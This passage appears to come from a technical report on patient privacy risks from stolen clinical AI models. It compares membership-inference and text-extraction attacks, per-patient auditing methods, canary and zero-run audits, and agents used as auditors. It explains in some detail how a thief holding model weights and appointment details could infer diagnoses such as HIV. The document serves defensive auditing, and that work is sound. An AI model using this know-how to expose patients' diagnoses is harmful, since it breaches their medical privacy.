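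Jawad and colleagues got far higher figures on some of the models they fine-tuned themselves. They used two public collections of notes, Augmented Clinical Notes and the synthetic Asclepius. For each collection, they trained on half the notes for a single pass and kept the other half as non-members. The table gives the share of members that each attack found at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

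| Model | Training data | Loss | Ratio | HT-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Augmented Clinical Notes | 31.5% | 38.8% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Augmented Clinical Notes | 26.4% | 28.4% | 38.4% |
| GPT-2 | Augmented Clinical Notes | 2.2% | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Asclepius | 2.3% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Asclepius | 2.2% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-2 | Asclepius | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.8% |

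HT-MIA beats the ratio attack in every row, though often by a smaller margin than in its headline results. For Llama on Augmented Clinical Notes, the AUCs are nearly identical (0.866 and 0.864), and the ratio attack is very slightly ahead at a false-positive rate of 10 percent. A thief could therefore learn most of what that model reveals about membership from the ratio attack, which only divides one loss by another.

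### Why the results differ so much

The plain loss attack found 31.5 percent of members for the small models and 1.46 percent for Llemr, so a better attack does not explain the gap. Nemecek and colleagues had the version of Llemr from before fine-tuning but did not use it as a reference in an attack. Doing so might well have raised their figure, but judging by the table, probably not to anything like 40 percent.

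The training data seems to matter more. With the same Llama model and training settings, the test identified 42.5 percent of members from one collection and 8.2 percent from the other. One likely reason is that a language model wrote the Asclepius notes. Machine-written text tends to be predictable, which leaves less for another model to memorize. Llemr's question-and-answer pairs might be predictable too, since one can often work out the answer from the record that comes with the question.

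However, the question-and-answer format does not by itself protect training records. Lu and colleagues attacked models fine-tuned on HealthCareMagic, a set of medical questions and answers, and reached an AUC of 0.94. Their method adds similar text to the model's input and measures how much this improves the prediction. The improvement is small for training records because the model has already learned most of what it can from them. Even an older attack that uses only the least likely tokens reached an AUC of 0.84 on that data, compared with about 0.51 on Llemr.

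Model size has some effect on leakage. GPT-2, with 124 million weights, leaked much less than the two larger models in the table, and Jagannatha and colleagues saw a similar pattern. It is hard to say whether size affected the Llemr result, because Nemecek and colleagues report neither the model's size nor the number of training passes.

The number of passes is also a poor guide to leakage when comparing studies. Leakage rose with each pass in the 2021 experiments but was still under 10 points after four, whereas Jawad and colleagues found over 40 percent of members after one. Their learning rate was ten times as high, so each update moved the weights further. A regulator therefore learns little about the risk from an owner's statement that the model "only saw the data once".

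For many owners, the biggest difference may be whether they trained all the weights or only an adapter. Jawad and colleagues trained all the weights. Ilić and colleagues tried both methods on XSum, a set of news articles, and measured the share of members that EZ-MIA found at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Using an adapter instead of full fine-tuning lowered that share from 82.6 to 1.5 percent for GPT-2, from 98.6 to 7.7 percent for a larger version of GPT-2, and from 99.0 to 17.6 percent for Llama-2 with seven billion weights.

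An adapter therefore reduces the risk a great deal, but less so in the larger models, which a clinic would now be likely to use. The results also cover only news articles and one set of adapter settings. A clinic that trains a bigger adapter for longer could see more leakage.

### How often a positive answer is right

Suppose the thief has a list of 1,000 candidates, 50 of whom were in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, an attack wrongly flags 9.5 of the 950 non-members on average. If it also finds 40 percent of the members, roughly what HT-MIA achieved on Augmented Clinical Notes, it correctly flags 20 people, and 68 percent of all its flags are correct. If it finds 1.46 percent of the members, as on Llemr, about 7 percent of its flags are correct. Picking names at random would be right 5 percent of the time.

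| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Positive answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.46% (loss attack, Llemr) | 1% | 0.7 | 9.5 | 7% |
| 8.2% (HT-MIA, Llama on Asclepius) | 1% | 4.1 | 9.5 | 30% |
| 40% (close to HT-MIA, Llama on Augmented Clinical Notes) | 1% | 20 | 9.5 | 68% |
| 66.3% (EZ-MIA, GPT-2 on Wikipedia text) | 1% | 33.2 | 9.5 | 78% |
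| 14.0% (same attack and model) | 0.1% | 7.0 | 0.95 | 88% |

The last two rows describe the same attack with different cutoffs. With the stricter cutoff, the thief finds far fewer members but can be more certain about each. A blackmailer who needs only a few victims would prefer it, so a low true-positive rate shouldn't reassure an owner if the false-positive rate is also low.

The 7-point figure from 2021 has the same problem. An attack that flags 57 percent of members and 50 percent of non-members has a leakage of 7 points, and so does one that flags 8 percent and 1 percent. On the list of 1,000, the first attack's positive answers would be right less than 6 percent of the time, and the second's 30 percent. The loss attack in that study set its cutoff at the average training loss, which would flag very roughly half the members, so it was probably closer to the first, useless attack.

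The same reasoning applies to a single LiRA score. A likelihood ratio of 79 multiplies the attacker's starting odds by 79. For someone on the list of 1,000, those odds are 50 to 950, so the score raises the probability of membership from 5 percent to 81 percent. If only one candidate in a thousand were a member, the same score would raise the probability to 7 percent.

A thief may not know the test's false-positive rate. Researchers choose their cutoff using records they know were not in the training data, and they need thousands of these records to estimate a rate of 0.1 percent. Niu and colleagues derive a cutoff mathematically instead, but their method still needs reference models. A thief with neither such records nor reference models can rank candidates by how likely they are to have been in the training data, but can't tell where to set the cutoff.

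Published rates are also averages over records. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of test. One takes a single model and tries many records, which describes the stolen model as a whole. The other takes a single record and retrains the model many times with and without it, which describes how much this kind of training exposes a particular person. The paper's strongest attack reached an AUC of 0.98 on the records most vulnerable to it. A few patients can therefore be seriously exposed even when the overall AUC is near 0.54. Jagannatha and colleagues found that patients with rarer combinations of diagnoses tended to leak more, and Knolle and colleagues have since examined medical models patient by patient.

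### When the comparison is unfair

A membership test can appear to succeed without measuring membership. Suppose an auditor uses the clinic's notes from before 2025 as members and later notes as non-members. The later notes mention newer drugs and follow a new template, so someone could tell the two sets apart without running the model. An attack that picks up on these differences will score high regardless of what the model memorized.

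This objection comes mainly from research on pretraining, where outsiders can't choose which documents go into the training data and have to assemble the two groups afterwards. Ilić and colleagues, summarizing 2024 work by Duan and colleagues, write that attacks on large pretrained models often fail and that apparent successes often come from differences between the two groups. They argue that fine-tuning differs because the datasets are much smaller and developers often train on them several times.

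Researchers who do the fine-tuning themselves can also avoid the problem by splitting one dataset at random and training on one part. To check that the parts are alike, they can train a classifier to tell members from non-members using only how often each word occurs in a text, without any output from the model. If the classifier succeeds, the comparison is unfair. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.493 for such a check, no better than guessing. Simple attacks on the model scored a little under 0.6, so the weak signal they detected did come from the model.

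The Llemr paper used the developers' own split for its test and acknowledges criticism of comparisons put together after training. This problem is unlikely to explain the low score, because differences in date or style between the two sets usually make an attack look better than it is. If there were any such differences, the true leakage was probably even lower.

The objection matters again when a thief attacks a real model, because nobody gives the thief a fair list of candidate records. Fine-tuning on a clinic's notes makes the model better at predicting anything written in that clinic's style. If the thief compares this clinic's letters with letters from other hospitals, the ratio attack will tend to flag all of the clinic's letters, including those of patients whose records were never in the training data. The flags on those patients' letters are false positives, but if the clinic treats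 HIV, showing that it wrote a man's letter may harm him as much as showing that the model was trained on it. A letter that names the clinic would reveal who wrote it without any model.

To estimate leakage fairly, an owner can compare patients in the training data with patients from the same clinic and years whom the developers left out at random. The split should be by patient, not by note. If a patient has notes on both sides, some of the notes treated as non-members will contain sentences the model trained on, because text is copied between visits. This makes the two groups look more alike and understates the leakage. Jagannatha and colleagues split their data by patient, but they suspected that standard instructions and pasted text shared between different patients' notes still made the two groups harder to tell apart.

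### Partial and paraphrased records

These tests mostly assume that the attacker has the exact text from the training data, which few people outside the clinic would have. An insurer might have one letter from a patient's record of forty notes. A former spouse might know the diagnosis and the month of the appointment but have no documents.

Nemecek and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the facts in a record but not its exact wording. They instructed a chatbot model to reword each question and answer while keeping the medical facts, names and numbers, then averaged the loss over up to three versions. The AUC was 0.5397, against 0.5392 with the original text. They regard this as the more realistic test. Rewording did not weaken the attack, but the attack had hardly worked on the original text, so there was little room for it to get worse. An attack such as HT-MIA depends on particular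 words that the model predicts poorly. A paraphrase would replace some of these words but might keep a rare drug name or a laboratory value, so it would probably weaken the attack without defeating it.

An attacker with only an excerpt has fewer tokens to work with. Jawad and colleagues calculated how many hard tokens would keep the rates of missed members and wrongly flagged non-members each at or below 5 percent. They assumed that tokens behave independently, which they admit is not true of real text. If fine-tuning raises the probability of hard tokens 20 percentage points more often in members than in non-members, 150 hard tokens are enough. If the difference is 40 points, 38 are enough. When one token in five counts as hard, a text with 150 hard tokens is 750 tokens long, or about a page. With both error rates at exactly 5 percent, still only half the people flagged on the list of 1,000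 would be members.

Combining several excerpts about the same person can give an attacker a stronger signal. When Jagannatha and colleagues averaged the loss over all of a patient's text, they found more leakage than for single passages or single hospital admissions. They thought a realistic attacker would have a snippet of someone's record. An attacker with snippets from many visits may be able to tell more clearly whether the person's record was in the training data than one with a single complete letter.

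## Auditing the stolen model patient by patient

The owner can test a stolen model better than most thieves, because the owner has the complete records and knows whose data went into training. The simplest audit is to run one membership test on everybody and report a single AUC. If the AUC is close to 0.5, the test does not work on the typical patient, but it may still work on some.

Suppose a clinic trained a model on 10,000 patients, and the test has an AUC of 0.99 for 100 of them and 0.50 for the rest. The average AUC is 0.505, so an owner who saw only the average would conclude that the attack had failed, even though a thief could recognize 100 people's records almost without error.

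Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI*, attacked diagnostic models trained on seven real clinical datasets of images, electrocardiograms and health records. One dataset had 21,799 electrocardiograms and another had 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. For some patients the attack succeeded almost every time, even when its overall result was barely better than guessing.

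### Training models with and without each patient

To measure one patient's exposure, an auditor needs models trained with that patient's records and models trained without them. Training a separate set for each of 10,000 patients would take far too long. Random halves solve this, because the same models can serve every patient. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, followed Knolle's design on chest X-rays:

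1. Train 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so that every patient is in the training data of exactly 100 models.
2. Run every record through all 200 models and score how confident each model is in the correct answer. For X-rays with 14 possible findings, the score is the average log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer on each finding.
3. For each record, compare the 100 scores from models that trained on the patient with the 100 scores from models that did not, and compute an AUC.
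4. Combine the AUCs of a patient's records into one score for the patient.

All of a patient's records go into a model's training data together or stay out together. Otherwise a model could count as "trained without" one X-ray even though it had trained on another X-ray of the same chest, taken a day later.

If both sets of scores follow bell curves, step 3 has a simple formula:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)).

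The means and standard deviations are the ones the likelihood-ratio attack uses, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. In the earlier example, the scores averaged 3.5 with the patient's record and 1 without it, and both standard deviations were 1. The AUC is Φ(2.5 / √2) = Φ(1.77), or about 0.96. If an auditor had one model trained with the record and one trained without it, and guessed that the higher-scoring model was the one trained with it, the guess would be right about 96 percent of the time.

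A thief has only one model, so this figure is not the thief's chance of being right. A cutoff that wrongly flags 1 percent of the models trained without this patient's data would correctly flag 57 percent of the models trained with it. A cutoff that wrongly flags 0.1 percent would correctly flag 28 percent. For a patient with an AUC of 0.90, the same two cutoffs would correctly flag about 30 and 10 percent.

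The AUC also describes how much this kind of training tends to expose a patient, but the stolen model may have memorized more or less than usual. The owner can run the patient's record through the stolen model and check which of the two bell curves better fits the result. It is hard to avoid training the comparison models on half as many patients as the stolen model. Models tend to memorize more of a smaller dataset, so the audit may somewhat overstate the exposure.

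The owner can do all this after a theft if the original data, code and settings still exist. The main requirement is computing time. Training on half the patients takes about half as long, so training 200 models takes roughly 100 times as long as training the original. If the original took six hours on one machine, the audit would take 25 days on that machine, or about a day on 25 of them.

An owner who can't train 200 models could train 20 instead, but the results would be much noisier. With 200 models, about one in a hundred unexposed patients with a single record would have an AUC above 0.6 by chance. With 20 models, that threshold rises to roughly 0.8. The smaller audit could still find the patients whom an attack identifies almost perfectly, but it would miss many of those at moderate risk.

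### Who is most exposed

Knolle and colleagues found that attacks were disproportionately successful against underrepresented groups. They compared patients by disease status, self-reported race, insurance, sex and imaging protocol. A patient may stand out in the training data because a technician used an unusual scanner setting, which neither the patient nor the doctor would think of as sensitive.

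Knolle told Physics World that patients from underrepresented minorities tend to be over-represented among the 1 percent of patients at highest risk. Most members of such a group could still be at low risk, so an owner can't use group membership to decide who is exposed. But the over-representation is a reason to check that the audit includes enough people from small groups.

The number of highly exposed patients also rose substantially with model capacity. *Study reveals privacy risks in medical AI* (2026), published by TUM, the lead researchers' university, warns that the problem could therefore get much worse as hospitals adopt larger models.

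In an Imperial College London article, Ntumba quotes Ben Glocker, one of the researchers, on a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether cancer immunotherapy will work. As with the HIV clinic, knowing that someone was in the training data could reveal a diagnosis that their blood test alone might not.

Knolle and colleagues tested only membership inference, and they leave open whether the same patients are most at risk from other attacks.

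### The chest X-ray follow-up

Askari and Golnari sampled 15,000 patients from each of two public X-ray collections, CheXpert and NIH ChestX-ray14, and audited 10,500 from each. They used public encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained only a small classifier on those numbers. The classifier was either linear, meaning a weighted sum, or a neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units.

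| Dataset | Encoder and classifier | Overall AUC | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Patients with an AUC of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.568 | 0.47% | 0.0% |
| CheXpert | BiomedCLIP, network | 0.698 | 1.62% | 2.9% |
| CheXpert | RAD-DINO, linear | 0.694 | 2.88% | 1.4% |
| CheXpert | RAD-DINO, network | 0.907 | 12.43% | 59.6% |
| NIH | BiomedCLIP, network | 0.618 | 1.30% | 1.1% |
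| NIH | RAD-DINO, network | 0.810 | 7.16% | 16.8% |

The second and third rows have nearly the same overall AUC, but the second has about 300 highly exposed patients and the third about 150. The third row has the higher share of members found at a low false-positive rate, so neither that share nor the overall AUC can replace a count of exposed patients. In the fifth row, the overall AUC is only 0.618, yet about 115 patients have an AUC of at least 0.9.

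To see how high patients would score by chance, Askari and Golnari randomly reassigned which models counted as trained with each patient. Any remaining difference between the two sets of scores was noise. After this reassignment, only 1 percent of patients scored above about 0.606, so chance can't explain the scores above 0.9. But a patient who scores 0.58 may not be exposed at all.

The results agree with Knolle's on the main points. Risk was uneven, and classifiers with more capacity leaked more. The extra leakage did not come with better diagnoses. On CheXpert with RAD-DINO, the network diagnosed slightly worse than the linear classifier. Training length affected leakage about as much as classifier size did. The same network had a membership AUC of 0.694 after five passes over the data and 0.907 after 30, with the same diagnostic accuracy.

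The two studies addressed different questions about which groups are most exposed. Askari and Golnari tested whether patients were more exposed when a simple classifier could easily predict their sex, race or age from the encoder's output. They found practically no relationship in any of the 72 comparisons on CheXpert. Removing most of the demographic information that a linear classifier could read did not reduce leakage either. For the most exposed model, the AUC went from 0.907 to 0.913.

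This doesn't contradict Knolle's finding, because the analysis adjusted for group size. If members of small groups are exposed because the model was trained on few people like them, that adjustment would remove the effect. According to Askari and Golnari, Knolle and colleagues also found that group size partly explains why some groups are over-represented among the most exposed.

Patients with many findings, rare findings or few similar images in the dataset tended to be more exposed. But when Askari and Golnari scored each patient by the average across their records or by one random record, all the traits they measured together explained only 7 to 30 percent of the variation in exposure between patients. An owner therefore can't reliably identify the exposed patients from their charts and has to measure their exposure.

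These figures come from small classifiers on fixed encoders, so they may not apply to a hospital that trains a whole image model. RAD-DINO's developers had also trained the encoder on CheXpert images. The researchers therefore treat its CheXpert results as an upper bound for an encoder suited to radiology.

### Combining a patient's records

Askari and Golnari scored each patient by the highest AUC among their records. This inflates the scores of patients with many records, because each record is another chance to get a high AUC by luck. In an audit with 200 models, chance typically moves a record's AUC by about 0.04 in either direction. Unexposed patients with one record would score 0.50 on average. If they had 20 records and the errors were independent, their highest AUC would average about 0.58. X-rays of the same person resemble each other, so the actual inflation would be smaller, but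 not zero.

The effect was large enough to be misleading. When each patient was scored by their highest-scoring record, the number of images explained 19 to 33 percent of the variation between patients. When the score was the average over a patient's records, or came from one record picked at random, the number of images explained at most 4 percent for most models. For the linear classifier on RAD-DINO, it still explained 14 percent with the average and 11 percent with the random record, so having more images may sometimes really increase a patient's risk.

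Which score to use depends on which of a patient's records the thief might have. The average score measures the risk from a thief with one arbitrary letter or scan, and the highest measures the risk from a thief who happens to have the most revealing one. To keep chance from inflating the highest score, the owner can pick each patient's most exposed record using half of the models and then score it using the other half. A thief with several records could exceed even the highest score by combining them into a stronger test than any one record allows.

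### Planted records and single-run audits

Owners who can't train hundreds of models can plant canaries, which are artificial records added to the training data to see whether the model memorizes them. The phone numbers and email addresses that Noor and colleagues planted were canaries. Canaries expose nobody, and the auditor can make them as distinctive as necessary.

Auditors traditionally train the model hundreds or thousands of times, including a canary in some runs and not in others. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed that an auditor can get a valid result from a single run by using many canaries at once. Before training, the auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it. After training, the auditor scores all the canaries, guesses that the highest-scoring ones were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were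 not, and makes no guess about the rest.

The share of correct guesses gives a lower bound on epsilon, the number that sets how strict a differential privacy guarantee is. Epsilon limits how far the model can shift the odds that any one record was in the data. A coin flip starts the odds at even, so the model can raise them to at most *e*^ε to 1, which means that

chance of a correct guess ≤ *e*^ε / (*e*^ε + 1).

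Without delta, a small allowance for failure, the limit on an auditor's accuracy is 73 percent when epsilon is 1 and 98.2 percent when it is 4. An auditor who guessed right 90 percent of the time over very many canaries would know that epsilon was at least about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9.

Steinke and colleagues tested this on image classifiers trained with differential privacy. For proven epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit established lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At an epsilon of 8, planting 5,000 canaries lowered the classifier's accuracy from 78 to 76 percent. The auditor in these tests saw every training step and could insert artificial gradients. When the auditor could plant only images and see only the finished model, the bounds were weaker, and adding more ordinary training data weakened them further.

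*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gets a higher lower bound on epsilon from a single run. Earlier methods reduce each canary's score to a guess of "in" or "out", which discards the strength of the evidence. The new method keeps the scores and fits a bell curve to each group. At a proven epsilon of 8, its lower bound was about 6.7, compared with 3.3 for the 2023 method and 4.7 for a later one. But it uses the noisy gradients from every training step, which few owners save unless they have planned an audit.

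Single-run audits usually find less leakage than audits that use repeated runs. One reason is that some canaries are easier to predict than others whether or not the model trained on them, a problem that also affects the loss threshold. Canaries can also interfere with each other. If two are similar, training on one makes the model better at predicting the other, and the auditor may wrongly guess that both were in the data. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) therefore designs canaries that strongly affect their own scores but barely affect those of other canaries. Its method needed up to 100 times less computing to design canaries than earlier methods did.

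An audit can also fail because the canaries never reach the model. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), researchers planted 500 mislabeled images as canaries, and their defense filtered out about 75 percent of them, substantially lowering the measured leakage. A hospital's ordinary data-cleaning software could do the same by accident. If it removed the canaries but kept real patients' unusual records, the audit would understate the risk to those patients.

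Nobody can add canaries to a model after it has been stolen. The owner could train a new model with them, but that would test the training method rather than the stolen weights. A single-run audit also doesn't give a score for each real patient.

### Auditing without retraining

An owner who planted no records in the training data can still audit the stolen weights directly. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) compares records known to be in the training data with records known not to be. If the developers set aside a random group of patients for testing before they trained the model, that random choice can replace the coin flips that decide which planted records are used in training. The only computing required is running the records through the model.

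Any other difference between the two groups could again be mistaken for leakage. Cebere and colleagues correct for this with a classifier that uses only the records to estimate how likely each one is to be a member. If the classifier already gives a record a 99 percent chance of being a member, a correct guess by the attack is weak evidence of leakage, and the method usually discards that guess. It usually keeps guesses about records that the classifier can't confidently assign to either group.

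One test of this method used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, with machine-written text as the non-members. It measured leakage as the distance between two bell curves, in standard deviations. Leakage appeared to be 1.86 without the correction and was between 0.67 and 0.76 with it. In another test, with two unrelated email collections, the classifier could tell the groups apart so well that the corrected bound was zero. An owner who used another hospital's notes as non-members could also get a bound of zero.

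Even an official test set can be a poor comparison. Cebere and colleagues looked at a collection of wildlife photographs whose test set was supposed to match the training set, but their classifier could tell the two apart with an AUC of up to 0.847. The photographs also included near-identical frames of the same animal, which can hide memorization just as text copied between notes can.

| Audit | Training runs | When it is possible | What it measures |
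|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison models on random halves | About 200 | After the theft, with the original data and code | Exposure of each patient |
| One canary, repeated runs | Hundreds or thousands | After the theft, but only on new models | Leakage from the training method |
| Many canaries, single run | One | Only if planned before training | Leakage from that training run |
| Known members and non-members | None | After the theft, ideally with a random test set | Leakage from the stolen model overall |

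### AI agents as auditors

Many clinics have nobody who could carry out these audits, and AI agents may help. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested three language models as auditors. Each was given a trained clinical model, a patient dataset and written instructions for four security tests, including membership inference, and had to write and run the code itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their runs correctly, and GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. The 54 runs cost about $47 in fees.

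The instructions included an outline of each attack's code, and the clinical models were simple ones, such as logistic regression. But in *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026), agents designed and implemented their own membership tests, which performed as well as the best existing ones. So an agent could probably write the code for a clinic's patient-by-patient audit, though the clinic would still have to pay for the computing.

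The clinic would also have to ask for an audit that measures the risk to each patient. The membership test in Eniolade's instructions used at most 200 members and as many non-members, and produced a single accuracy figure. In the reference results this figure was never above 52 percent, hardly better than guessing, so the models scored well for privacy. Knolle's results show that such an average is a poor guide to the risk for individual patients. The figure made up only a quarter of an overall security score, so a clinic that looked only at the total would learn even less.

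### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack gives the owner a lower bound on how much the model leaks. A better attack might still succeed where one has failed, as the likelihood-ratio attack did on images where attacks based on a loss threshold had failed.

The mathematics of differential privacy has the same asymmetry. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) gives the formula for turning an attack's success rates into a bound:

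ε ≥ log((TPR − δ) / FPR).

A successful attack rules out small values of epsilon, but no result can rule out large ones. To allow for luck, the auditor uses the lowest true-positive rate and the highest false-positive rate that fit the data. If that true-positive rate is no greater than delta, the formula gives no positive bound. The auditor also applies a matching formula to how well the attack recognizes non-members, and uses the higher of the two bounds.

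Suppose an attack with a cutoff fixed in advance flags 20 of the 100 models trained with a patient and 1 of the 100 trained without them. If delta is negligible, the measured rates give an epsilon of 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. But at 95 percent confidence, the true rates could be as close as 12.7 and 5.4 percent, so the lower bound on epsilon is only about 0.8. Even an attack that classified all 200 models correctly would show only that epsilon was at least 3.3. A low bound may therefore mean only that the auditor trained too few models.

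Only a mathematical proof, such as the one differentially private training provides, can set an upper limit on what present and future attacks could reveal about membership. Without such a proof, an owner who reports a negative audit should list the attacks, the number of comparison models and the highest patient scores, so that whoever decides on notification can see how thorough the search was.

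## Recovering text from models trained on records

In an extraction attack, the thief gives the model a few words or facts and reads what it writes next. A language model produces text whether or not it has memorized a matching record, so a fluent note about a named patient could be a copy of a real one or made up.

### What the prompt contains and what counts as a match

The usual test gives the model the opening of a training record, say the first 50 tokens of a note, and compares its continuation with the rest of the record. Li and colleagues ran this test with openings of different lengths on the models they fine-tuned on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals. They counted a record as memorized if the output shared 30 consecutive tokens with it. The table gives the share of records counted as memorized for one of their models, Med-Llama-3-8B.

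| Tokens in the prompt | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00% | 4.63% |
| 100 | 0.06% | 7.53% |
| 200 | 1.03% | 22.27% |
| 300 | 5.18% | 25.88% |
| 500 | 8.82% | 30.52% |

With the longest prompts, the model matched 8.82 percent of the records before it had trained on any of them, probably because the later parts of a record often repeat the earlier parts. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for about 22 of the 30.52 percentage points. The longer prompts would also work only for a thief who already had about a page of the patient's record, and few thieves would.

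Published rates can also differ because researchers count different things. Suppose a model writes 600 tokens, 30 of which match the patient's record. By the measure in the table, that record counts as a full success. Ronaghi and colleagues instead report the share of the output that matches the record, which here would be 5 percent. A rate of 30 percent by one measure therefore can't be compared directly with a rate of 86 percent by the other.

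Thirty tokens is roughly twenty words, long enough that ordinary sentences rarely match by accident. But a phone number or the words "HIV positive" are much shorter, so a test for long matches alone will miss them. For short secrets, testers check whether the model completes the exact number or name. Exact matching also misses paraphrases. When Li and colleagues used looser measures of overlap and meaning, they found up to twice as many possible cases of memorization.

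Most of these tests use one output per prompt, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. A thief with the weights can generate thousands of outputs for the same patient, so the published rates probably understate what a thief could recover about one person.

### Separating shared text from facts about one person

Clinical notes contain long passages that reveal nothing about the patient. A doctor's software may insert the same list of absent symptoms into thousands of notes, and a model that reproduces the list matches 30 tokens of its training data without exposing anyone.

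Ronaghi and colleagues used two checks to separate this text from the rest. They wrote pattern-matching rules that label section headings, lists of absent symptoms, "last reviewed" stamps and cross-references as template text. They also searched the entire training set for each copied passage and counted how many patients' notes contained it. They tested the rules by reading 200 labeled passages. The labels were correct for all 100 passages marked as template text and for 94 of the 100 marked as clinically revealing.

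When the prompt contained a patient's appointment details, 36 percent of the copied tokens were template text. The share was about 87.5 percent in the review of systems, the part of a note that lists symptoms by body system. The history of the present illness and the past medical history were mostly revealing text. Of the copied passages, 45 percent appeared in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9 percent in the notes of more than 8,000 patients.

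A passage shared by many patients' records can still reveal something about one of them. A sentence stating that the patient has type 2 diabetes may occur word for word in hundreds of notes. If the model writes it in response to one man's name and date of birth, and wouldn't have written it for a similar man outside the training data, it has revealed his diagnosis. The number of patients who share a passage is therefore a poor measure of harm on its own. The owner also needs to compare what the model writes about patients in the training data with what it writes about similar patients outside it.

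### What an attacker learns from an appointment reminder

The study by Ronaghi and colleagues is the most informative for an owner because it starts from what an attacker might realistically know. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on notes from 192 small family practices, dated 2019 to 2025, that still contained names and other identifiers. The average patient had 14 notes. The researchers then asked the model to write a note about a patient, giving it more information at each of six levels.

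For each of six sensitive diagnoses, OpenAI's language model GPT-5 classified whether each output attributed the diagnosis to the patient, using outputs for 200 training patients and their 200 matches from outside the training data. The table shows the average AUC over the six diagnoses for the training patients.

| What the attacker knows | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children | 0.53 |
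| The same, with the patient's name | 0.57 |
| The same, with the name and a list of medications | 0.59 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice location | 0.74 |
| The same, with the main reason for the visit | 0.72 |
| The same, with the reason and the history of the present illness | 0.71 |

Before giving the model a medication list, the researchers removed drugs that would reveal the diagnosis. For the first three levels, the AUC was at most 0.024 higher for training patients than for the matched patients, so the model's predictions came mostly from general patterns. The difference became large only when the model was given the appointment details, which are available to a receptionist or anyone who sees the patient's appointment reminder.

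The average share of a generated note that matched the patient's own notes also rose, from 4.8 percent at the lowest level of attacker knowledge to 85.6 percent at the highest, with the largest increase when the attacker got the appointment details. At that level, 95.9 percent of outputs contained at least one 30-token match. Those outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes, although the prompt described a single visit. More than a quarter of the copied passages joined text from several notes. An attacker with a reminder for a routine checkup could therefore recover something the patient told the doctor years earlier.

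Giving the model the start of the note raised the share of copied text but slightly lowered the average AUC for diagnoses. The model may have gone on to describe that day's complaint, such as a sore throat. The researchers also excluded patients whose reason for the visit or recent history mentioned the diagnosis, so the patients differed somewhat between levels.

The results varied widely by diagnosis. The next table covers prompts with appointment details.

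| Diagnosis | Outputs scored | AUC | Positive predictive value | Share of all training patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 76 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 7.7% |
| HIV | 62 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.99% |
| Bipolar disorder | 107 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 4.3% |
| PTSD | 79 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 4.2% |
| Anxiety | 116 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 65.7% |
| Depression | 152 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 48.4% |

The depression result is not clearly better than guessing. Abortion and HIV may be easier to recover because doctors record them in distinctive words and copy them from note to note, while a model can plausibly write "anxiety" into almost any of these patients' notes.

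Most of this success came from the training data. Among matched patients who weren't in that data, the AUC for abortion was 0.29 lower and the AUC for HIV was close to chance. The HIV groups weren't well matched on sex, so that result is slightly less certain than the others. But the prompt also included sex at the lower levels of knowledge, where the average AUC differed little between the groups.

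A person checked a sample of 300 outputs and found that 19 of the automated judge's 51 positive verdicts were wrong, usually because the judge had inferred a diagnosis from symptoms alone. The researchers then reviewed all 1,084 positive verdicts that rested only on symptoms and reversed 890 of them. The published results include these corrections. An owner who automates such an audit without checking the verdicts could warn people about disclosures that never happened.

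### How far these results reach

The AUC covers only outputs that clearly stated whether the patient had the diagnosis. For HIV and appointment details, that left 62 of 200. Since each verdict is either yes or no, the AUC is just the average of two shares: patients with HIV whom the model correctly described as having it, and patients without HIV whom it correctly described as not having it. The published figures are consistent with 31 out of 49 and 13 out of 13:

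AUC = (31/49 + 13/13) / 2 = 0.82.

About 91 of the 200 patients had HIV, so the attack revealed the diagnosis for roughly a third of those with HIV. If an output that never mentions HIV counts as a "no", the AUC falls to about 0.67. The same adjustment lowers the AUC for abortion from 0.91 to about 0.78. These are still serious leaks, but a thief who picks one patient with HIV from this dataset and asks the model for a single note will usually learn nothing about that patient's HIV status.

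The positive predictive value of 1.00 needs even more caution, because 79 percent of the patients behind the 62 scored outputs had HIV. Imagine a thief who tries the attack on 10,000 people like those in the training data. About 99 have HIV, and the attack finds 34 of them. If it also wrongly attributes HIV to 1 percent of the other 9,901, then

positive predictive value = 34 / (34 + 99) = 26 percent.

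The real error rate could be higher or lower than 1 percent. The test produced no false positives among about 109 training patients without HIV, which is consistent with any rate up to about 2.7 percent. At a rate of 2.7 percent, only 11 percent of the thief's positive answers would be right, compared with 77 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent.

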